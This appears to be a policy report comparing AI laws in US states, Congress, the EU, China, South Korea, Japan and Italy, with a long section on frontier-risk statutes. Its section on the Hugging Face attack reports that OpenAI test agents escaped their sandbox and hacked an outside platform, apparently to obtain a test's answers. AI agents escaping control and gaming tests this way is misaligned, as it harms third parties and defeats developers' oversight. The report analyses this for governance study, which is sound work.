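Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. The technology industry had persuaded legislators to narrow the bill significantly, according to DU CAID, but the act was still among the most ambitious state laws on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and medical care. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The businesses using the systems also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's effects, tell people that they were using AI to decide about them, and let them appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and the duties were to begin on February 1, 2026.

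Businesses objected to the cost and Polis had signed the bill with reservations, so negotiations on changes began almost immediately. In 2025 the act's original sponsor proposed reducing the duties on businesses that use AI, but the parties could not agree. At a special session in August 2025, legislators instead delayed the start to June 30, 2026.

The delay gave opponents time to challenge the Colorado act. President Trump's order of December 2025 singled it out for criticism. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), the order probably contributed to the lawsuit, and the department had otherwise done little against state AI laws.

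In May 2026, weeks before the act was due to take effect, the legislature replaced most of it. The new version drops the general duty of care, the risk management programs and the required assessments. It still requires a business to tell people when automated technology helps decide something important about them, explain an unfavourable result, and let them correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. These duties start on January 1, 2027.

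So no company has yet had to comply with either version. A researcher who coded Colorado's law in 2024 would rightly have recorded detailed, binding measures against discrimination, with a fixed start date and an official to enforce them. The law would then have stayed on a list of enacted laws for two years without protecting any applicant for a job or a loan. The 2026 version is harder to code because its duties concern explanation and review. A researcher who coded it narrowly could file it under "lack of transparency" and conclude that Colorado no longer has a law on discrimination by AI.

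No other state followed Colorado. Legislators introduced dozens of comparable bills in 2025 and every one failed, according to *State Technology Policy Report 2025* by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues. Virginia's came closest, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it. Brennen and colleagues attribute this partly to the Trump administration's campaign against diversity programs. Texas did ban using AI to discriminate unlawfully, but proving a violation requires showing that the discrimination was intended, not just that one group got a worse result. Intent is difficult to show when a company has only bought a biased product.

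Narrower rules remain in place. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act in 2024 to forbid employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. California's civil rights agency issued regulations on automated hiring in 2025, but a count of statutes leaves these regulations out. In September 2026, California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 947, was awaiting the governor's decision. It would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, and Tobey and colleagues know of no other state with such a ban.

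### The US Congress

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, is the clearest case of Congress restricting what private people and companies may do with AI. Its criminal penalties applied immediately. Platforms' duty to remove reported images, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, took effect in May 2026. The act does not give victims a right to sue for damages, contrary to Stanford HAI's summary.

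The act regulates only one stage of the abuse, distribution. Ding and colleagues place it there on their map because it covers platforms where people post the images but not the models and apps that make them. A person who makes a deepfake but shows it to nobody doesn't break the act. States can go further because the act does not displace their own laws on intimate images, according to WashU Law's *Explicit Images*. Congress had passed nothing comparable on political deepfakes when Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes* reviewed the subject.

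Most other federal statutory text on AI is in the annual defence authorization acts and deals mainly with what the Pentagon buys and how it protects its systems. The act of December 2025, a typical example, orders the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, covering threats such as tampering with training data. It also tells the department to stop using models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and sets up a team to assess the models the department does use. One section creates a committee to study future systems far more capable than today's, including how to keep them under human control, but it puts no duty on the companies that might build them.

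These provisions bind the government and, through contracts, its suppliers. A developer that sells nothing to the military can ignore nearly all of them.

The defence acts help explain why two counts of American AI law can give opposite results. The MIT AI Risk Repository scores the documents in AGORA, and the five risks covered by the most documents are attacks on AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, privacy and lack of transparency. Fraud and targeted manipulation, the category that contains sexual deepfakes, isn't among them. But AGORA is mostly federal and mostly proposals, and it splits each defence act into many documents. In the state statutes, deepfakes lead by a wide margin and security flaws hardly appear. Both results are right, because Congress writes about AI mainly as a buyer, while states write about it mainly through criminal and consumer law.

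### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into levels by how much harm they could do and regulates each level differently. Most AI systems, such as spam filters, fall in the lowest level, which carries almost no new duties. Three groups of rules cover the higher levels.

The act's strictest rules ban certain uses of AI, including manipulating people into harming themselves, "social scoring" that punishes people for unrelated behaviour, predicting from someone's profile alone that they will commit a crime, and reading employees' or pupils' emotions. Police may use live facial recognition in public only in narrow circumstances.

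The high-risk rules take up much more of the text. They cover AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts, and stand-alone systems in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and critical infrastructure. A company that sells such a system must manage its risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and make the system accurate and secure.

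Finally, transparency duties apply to some systems whatever their risk. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, generators must mark their output in a machine-readable way, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has to disclose it. (A separate chapter puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable.)

In practice, the high-risk rules are less specific than this outline suggests. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split Articles 8 to 15 of the act into single requirements, mainly by finding each "shall" or "must". They removed sentences that only gave permissions, set the scope or addressed someone other than the companies, which left 87 requirements. Four raters then sorted each requirement by whether it deals directly with a risk specific to AI, prescribes a management process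 or requires documents.

| Subject of the article | Requirements | On risks specific to AI | On processes | On documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Record-keeping | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Information for users | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
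| Total | 87 | 27 (31%) | 40 (46%) | 20 (23%) |

All 18 of the act's requirements on risk management count as processes, but they oblige a company to find and reduce every known and reasonably foreseeable risk its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. The 31% figure therefore doesn't show that the act mostly ignores risks. European product law often works this way, with the statute setting a general goal, standards bodies supplying the technical detail, and the company proving that it has complied.

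The raters were also least consistent on the most important category, requirements on AI-specific risks. Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters, was 0.61, just inside the range researchers usually call substantial agreement. One pair of raters reached only 0.46. All four raters were AI engineers or researchers from the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers might have sorted the text differently.

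The team derived 40 sources of risk from the 27 requirements and from others that at least one rater had put in the same group. They mainly concern poor or biased data, weak human supervision, and attacks or errors. Some seem relevant to loss of control, such as the act's requirement that the people supervising a high-risk system can override and stop it. But this duty depends on how a customer uses the system. A hiring tool needs a stop function, while an experimental agent that its developer runs internally would generally fall outside the high-risk rules, however capable it was. The list omits unexpected emergent behaviour, which lists of AI risks usually include.

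Companies have to wait for these rules. The high-risk duties were to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026, but the technical standards were late and businesses complained of uncertainty. The Union amended the act in 2026, in a package known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The timetable now runs as follows:

- The bans have applied since February 2, 2025.
- Duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025.
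- Most transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026, though generators already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output.
- High-risk duties for stand-alone systems apply from December 2, 2027.
- High-risk duties for AI inside regulated products apply from August 2, 2028.

From December 2, 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. In the same package, the Union postponed its rules on hiring, credit and policing by 16 months. A count of laws in force at the end of 2026 would therefore include the AI Act for manipulation, some surveillance, deepfakes and general-purpose models. Its detailed measures against discrimination, like Colorado's, have been enacted but will not yet be in force.

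### China, South Korea, Japan and Italy

China has no general AI statute. Its binding AI rules each deal with one technology and come mainly from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, often together with other ministries.

The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to services that decide what people see, buy or are assigned to do. Users must be able to switch off personalized recommendations. Companies may not use algorithms to charge customers unreasonably different prices or to get minors addicted. Platforms that assign deliveries must protect workers' pay and rest. Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the regulator.

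The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. Providers must use lawfully obtained training data, protect personal information and take steps against discrimination. They must also ensure that output upholds "core socialist values" and does not call for the overthrow of the state. A provider able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch.

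The labelling rules, which regulators issued in March 2025, took effect that September. AI-made text, images, audio and video need a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's data. Online platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users when content appears to be AI-made. This goes further than California's or Europe's approach, which puts most of the duties on the companies whose tools make the content.

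Under the MIT taxonomy, the Chinese measures would count as broad, since they touch on discrimination, privacy, misinformation, addiction and working conditions. The taxonomy fits them badly on censorship, because it treats mass censorship as a misuse of AI, while the measures require providers to censor. A coder who relied on the phrase "preventing harmful content" would give the same score to a Chinese rule against dissent and an American rule against chatbots that encourage suicide.

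South Korea's approach is closer to Europe's. Much of its AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, promotes the industry by giving the government a legal basis for a national AI strategy, support measures and standards. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI and label AI-generated content. For high-impact systems, in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, they must also manage risks, explain results and provide human supervision. Further safety duties apply to models above a computing threshold. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

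Japan's 2025 law aims almost entirely to promote AI. It sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, requires a national AI plan and describes responsibilities for businesses and researchers, but sets no penalties for ignoring them. Italy, which in September 2025 became the first EU member to pass its own AI law, mostly adds national detail to the AI Act. Its law also makes it a crime to cause harm by spreading a deepfake without the consent of the person shown, punishable by one to five years in prison.

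The AI Index counts ten AI laws in Japan and one in China, although China's rules require far more of companies than Japan's 2025 act does. Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws doesn't measure their significance, because a single major act can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. The clearest example is the single European AI Act compared with the 144 American state laws of 2025.

### Jurisdictions and risks compared

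The table shows which of the seven kinds of risk the main AI-specific laws address, with a row added for emotional dependence on chatbots. It omits general laws that also apply to AI, and Japan's AI act, which puts no enforceable duties on companies.

| Risk | US Congress | US states | European Union | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and fraud | Crime to publish intimate images; removal in 48 hours | Laws in nearly every state, mostly against individuals | Labels; ban on tools for sexual deepfakes | Visible and hidden labels | Labels |
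| Discrimination | None | Narrow laws; Colorado's from 2027 | High-risk rules from December 2027 | Duties on generators; limits on unfair pricing | High-impact rules |
| Privacy | None | Some, on health data and facial recognition | Limits on facial recognition and profiling | Duties on generators and recommendations | Left mainly to general privacy law |
| Emotional dependence | None | Companion chatbot laws in 12 states, 3 in effect by September 2026 | Notice of AI; ban on harmful manipulation | Ban on addicting minors through recommendations | Notice of AI |
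| Security flaws | AI that the military buys | Few | High-risk rules from December 2027 | Assessments of some public services | High-impact rules |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | None on developers | Frontier laws in three states | Rules for the most capable models | Limits on content | Rules for the largest models |
| Concentration of power | None | Only laws on pricing software | None | None | None |
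| Loss of control | A study committee | Frontier laws in three states | Rules for the most capable models | None | Rules for the largest models |

Deepfakes are the only risk with binding rules in every column, and governments as different as China's and Italy's acted on them within a few years of each other. Rules that require telling people they are dealing with AI are nearly as common, probably because a notice costs a company little. Broad duties on companies are often delayed or weakened. Colorado postponed and then cut back its act, the European Union delayed its high-risk rules by 16 months, and South Korea put off its fines. Laws that punish an individual for one defined act have had no comparable delays, although courts have ruled against ones on elections.

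Almost no enacted AI laws in any jurisdiction address concentration of power. In 2025, California and New York passed laws against software that helps competitors coordinate prices or rents, but such coordination is a small part of the problem. Competition law may also apply to AI companies, but a count of AI laws doesn't include it.

Other features are specific to the United States, the only country where dozens of legislatures write separate statutes on the same narrow harm. This increases any count that includes state laws. US states also rely more than other governments on criminal penalties and private lawsuits, and give unusual attention to health insurers, therapists' licences and companion chatbots. The focus on companion chatbots may not stay American, since China's regulator proposed rules on humanlike chatbots in December 2025. The US government is also trying to stop states from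 regulating AI, while the European Commission has proposed easing Europe's rules.

The most important difference in the United States is that no general statute, federal or state, now requires companies to check their automated decisions for bias before using them on people. The empty cell for Congress makes this difference look larger than it is, because the Civil Rights Act already forbids employers to discriminate, with or without software. But that law is enforced mainly after the fact, when a rejected applicant suspects discrimination and can prove it, whereas the European and South Korean rules require companies to act beforehand.

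## Reading the laws on catastrophic risk and loss of control

California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea have each enacted rules for developers of the largest AI models. Counting these as five sets of rules on catastrophic risk would hide differences in how much harm they address, what they require of companies, and whether they mention loss of control. California's act has applied since January 1, 2026, but those of New York and Illinois take effect a year later, so of the three state laws only California's was in force in December 2026.

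### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law firm briefing *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (Mayer Brown, 2025) lists two main duties besides the safety framework and incident reports already described. Developers must post a report before offering a new frontier model to outsiders, and they must send their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

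The act centres on the framework, in which a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The act sets no minimum standard for these. A California Assembly committee noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that developers simply had to explain whether and how they manage the risks, which is still true of the final text. The act also requires developers to comply with the framework they publish. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, for up to $1 million each.

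SB 53 addresses loss of control in three places, two of which affect what a company's framework must cover. First, the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition imposes no duty by itself, but the framework has to address whatever falls within it. Second, the framework must cover the company's internal use of its own models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". This requirement is about as direct a reference to loss of control as any statute contains. To comply, a company must describe how it assesses and manages these risks, and then do what it described.

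The third place is the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines what a developer must report. There are four kinds:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or unauthorized access to them, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

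For the first three, somebody must already have come to harm. Only the last could give the state an early warning.

SB 53 also has whistleblower protections for employees who work on these risks. Developers may not punish them for warning the authorities about a serious danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. A later analysis by the same committee of the California Assembly lists the concessions to opponents. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers. Instead, a state department will send the legislature recommendations each year. Legislators made the bill stricter in one respect, lowering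 the harm threshold from more than 100 deaths to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had tried a much stricter bill first: SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (enacted in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | Over 10^26 operations |
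| Harm in question | Mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of that harm | None |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down before training starts | No requirement |
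| Independent audits | Every year | No requirement |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow it | Write, publish and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

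The veto of SB 1047 removed the substantive half of the bill, which would have required developers to be able to switch a model off, let auditors in, and hold back any model that was too dangerous. The maximum penalty for a company that broke these rules and caused harm would have been about $10 million or more, since the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to check who their customers were and be able to shut down the resources those customers used for training, according to a 2024 California Assembly committee analysis. The procedural half (plans, reports and whistleblower protection) survived in SB 53.

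Newsom gave three main reasons in his veto message. He said the bill selected models by cost and size, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored how people would use a model, and so applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he thought the bill lacked that evidence.

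The first reason fits badly with Newsom's later signing of SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and then narrows the field by revenue. A small, dangerous model would not be covered by SB 53, just as it would not have been covered by SB 1047. The third reason explains the difference between the bills better. If nobody knows which safeguards work, a law that makes companies disclose theirs is easier to defend than one that prescribes them. After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts on frontier models, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn those recommendations into law.

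### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way within a single bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments brought it close to California's act, removing the ban on release and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

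The remaining duty is to publish and follow a framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the American laws with European and Chinese ones. It reports that New York's framework must "describe in detail" how a developer tests whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk through misuse or loss of control, and what it does to prevent one. New York is stricter than California in one respect, giving companies 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a safety incident. It has also assigned oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

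### The European Union's systemic-risk duties

The EU AI Act uses a different term, "systemic risk", for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. A systemic risk is specific to those models' capabilities and has a significant effect on the European market, either because so many people use the models or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Its definition is therefore much wider than California's and could cover a model that spread discrimination across Europe.

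The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so more models exceed it. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by having testers attack it, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay, and to keep the model secure. The duty to reduce risk has no counterpart in SB 53, which requires only that a company follow its own plan. A European developer that followed a weak plan perfectly could therefore still be in breach of the act.

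Fines can also be much larger in Europe than in California. The European maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2026. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

But Article 55 doesn't mention loss of control. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, comes closest. It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves. Recitals help courts interpret an act but create no duties. A coder who read only the articles could therefore miss this brief mention and conclude that the AI Act doesn't address loss of control.

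The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, closes much of this gap. Zhang and colleagues explain that it singles out four systemic risks: loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct or shut down an AI system. A company that signs the Code promises to write a safety framework before it puts a model on the market and to divide each risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must describe capabilities that the company's models don't yet have, and the company must estimate when they will have them. It also agrees to run lighter tests at set points in a model's life, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing.

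The Code's deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. A company has two days to report that a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

Meta declined to sign the voluntary Code, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets Article 55. The statute makes reducing systemic risk a binding duty, and the Code explicitly states that loss of control is such a risk. A study that excludes voluntary documents will miss that statement and undercount what European developers have to do.

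### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves its threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 operations, the same as California's. Developers above it must identify, assess and reduce risks over the whole life of the system, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. The act does not define a catastrophe, and this duty covers risks in general without naming weapons or loss of control. The act's small fine applies only when a company ignores a correction order, so a first breach is not fined. Of the five sets of rules, this one has the weakest case for being listed under "loss of control" in a comparison table.

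China's government, by contrast, has named the risk but hasn't yet legislated on it. A national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, and includes preventing loss of control as a principle. Zhang and colleagues point out that this framework isn't binding, and that China's binding rules mainly target harmful content and security problems. They recommend that regulators require tests for catastrophic risks. Chinese developers already have to pass a security assessment before they launch a public chatbot, so there is an existing process through which regulators could require these tests.

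| Rules | Harm they define | Must the developer reduce the risk? | Largest penalty | Where loss of control appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Only as its own framework provides | $1 million per violation | Definitions and one required topic of the framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | Only as its own framework provides | $1 million, then $3 million | Required subject of the framework |
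| EU AI Act | Significant effect on the European market, with no figure | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Recital only |
| EU Code of Practice | Four named systemic risks | Yes, for signatories | None of its own | One of the four risks |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | None | Yes | About $20,000, for ignoring an order | Not named |

No law in the table combines an explicit reference to loss of control, a binding duty to reduce it and a large penalty. Europe comes closest if one reads the act and the Code together.

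### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about six months after SB 53 took effect, California had an incident of the kind the act's drafters had described. Agents running on experimental models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking ability. They reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved roughly 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

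SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state judged the attack to be below the act's reporting threshold. Nobody was injured, and opening five customer datasets is far short of causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The remaining type of reportable incident is deception of the developer. An agent that escapes a test has certainly got around its developer's controls, but the incident is reportable only if the agent also used "deceptive techniques" and there is evidence that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The state evidently did not think the attack met those conditions.

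Wiener has said that Newsom should have signed the original bill, and the text of SB 1047 supports him on incident reporting. It would have made companies report, within 72 hours, any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm because a model acted on its own without a user's request or because technical controls failed, even if no one had been hurt. Lawyers could still have argued over whether an attack to get a test's answer key "demonstrably" increased the risk of mass casualties, but OpenAI would have found it much harder to decide that it did not have to report to the state. It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Its duty of reasonable care might have led OpenAI to build a stronger test environment, or the company might have believed, as it apparently did, that the one it had was good enough.

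In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by extending it to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That wording would have covered the July attack, but it might not cover an agent that copied itself to an outside server without stealing anything. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts of their own within days of OpenAI's disclosure, and none of those incidents triggered the act either.

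### Whether disclosure addresses a risk

A disclosure law requires a company to publish what it will do about a danger and then to do it. The company chooses the measures, whereas a safety rule for a lift specifies how strong the cable must be. Regulators, journalists, competitors and employees can compare the company's conduct with what it published, and the state can sue if the two don't match.

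One good reason to prefer disclosure for AI is that nobody yet has an equivalent of the cable rule. Tests for loss of control are new and change with every generation of models, so a legislature that had written them into law in 2024 would by now be enforcing obsolete ones. The AI Safety Newsletter adds that governments can't respond to risks they don't know about, so they first need companies to disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the dangers. Publication also makes safety commitments harder to drop. Before 2026, a developer under pressure from a rival could quietly abandon a voluntary commitment, but now it has to either keep it or change its framework publicly.

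The main objection is that companies write the rules they are held to. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, told Fortune. Companies also have an incentive to keep their promises vague, because detailed promises give the state more to sue over and so expose careful developers to greater legal risk.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation focuses on detection in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It argues that without audits or inspections, California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The $1 million penalty is also a weakness. It is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier, and too small to affect the leading developers' release decisions.

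The best test of these arguments so far is the Midas Project's own complaint against OpenAI, which *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. It committed to rating each new model on the same four risks as the European Code, including loss of control, and to applying set safeguards at each rating. OpenAI then released three models, a preview and full version of GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing any of these ratings. It did assess the models under an older internal policy, but that policy has no category for loss of control. The Midas Project counts three violations. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the older policy remains the foundation of its approach, while the newer document explains how its practices match the regulations.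 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had given a similar answer in February, when a watchdog accused it of breaking the act with an earlier coding model.

If the Midas Project is right, the case supports both sides of the argument. An outside group with no special access found the omission by comparing two public documents, as disclosure is meant to allow. But OpenAI had released all three models by the time anyone complained. The breach would also be only a missing rating. SB 53 would not have stopped the company from giving its model the worst possible rating for loss of control and releasing it anyway, as long as its framework allowed this.

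A comparison of laws with experts' concerns should count SB 53 as a binding law on loss of control, because it is the only state law in force that names the risk. The comparison should also note that SB 53 requires disclosure but not tests or a working off-switch, a difference that mattered in July.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The front page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws that long predate modern AI, but not SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is the state's law on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares.

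The complaint applies each to different conduct. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that this was misleading because the company removed safeguards from models during testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and broke its own internal policies. This is an ordinary consumer-protection argument. The nuisance argument is more novel. Under it, the testing itself is a danger to everyone who uses a computer connected to the internet, much as a court might find a leaking chemical plant to be a danger to its neighbourhood.

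Neither law requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or depends on how much computing power went into a model. The state can therefore pursue incidents that SB 53 doesn't require companies to report. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports.

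SB 53 could still affect the case indirectly, although its own penalties are small. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a business practice is "unlawful" if it violates some other law, so proof that OpenAI broke its published framework might support a claim. Disclosure laws also give the state more company statements about safety that it could challenge as deceptive.

General law thus reaches loss of control at least far enough for a state to file a suit, but how much further is uncertain. OpenAI disputes the case. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and listed the reports and safeguards it has produced since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A judge may also doubt that an experiment inside a company's own systems can be a public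 nuisance. If the state wins, the civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be only $400,000, but it could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to users instead. The state is also seeking any profits from the practices and, more importantly, an order to stop them.

That order would be the closest thing in American law to a binding requirement to contain AI agents during testing. It would apply to one company, and only after an attack that Hugging Face happened to notice. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages. An agency with the right to inspect could have found out more without suing.

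Other states have also relied on their general powers. A coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show the tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI could decline the request.

A count of AI-specific laws leaves all of this out, though neither law in the California suit specifies in advance what tests a developer must run or what barriers it must build.

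### The bills in Congress

By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The blocking power goes beyond SB 53 and resembles the part of SB 1047 that Newsom rejected, except that the government would make the decision instead of the developer.

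The FRONTIER Act is the oldest and mildest of the three bills. Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original in July, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards and, like the others, leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

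Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would set up a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would both rely on independent organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters for loss of control because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI had not released. The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a description that fits the Hugging Face attack. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to cap how fast a company's models gain capabilities and to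 require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues note that this would in effect let the centre ban fully automated AI research. No enacted law in the jurisdictions above goes as far.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later. The White House has moved faster on audits. Its Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that President Trump announced in October, gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Because the executive branch set that deadline, a later president could drop it.

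All three bills will lapse if they have not passed when the congressional session ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress.

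## Getting a ranking of risks from experts and forecasters

Serious AI disasters have been too rare to calculate how often each kind happens, so a ranking of AI risks has to come from people's judgment. Some researchers ask specialists in AI risk, who know the subject but may be unusually worried about it, and others ask superforecasters, who have predicted unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments but may know little about AI. The survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues is the most useful for a comparison with laws, because it covers the same 24 risks that researchers have used to sort legal texts.

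### How the Delphi study worked

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously in several rounds. After each round they see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the written reasons help anyone who misunderstood a question.

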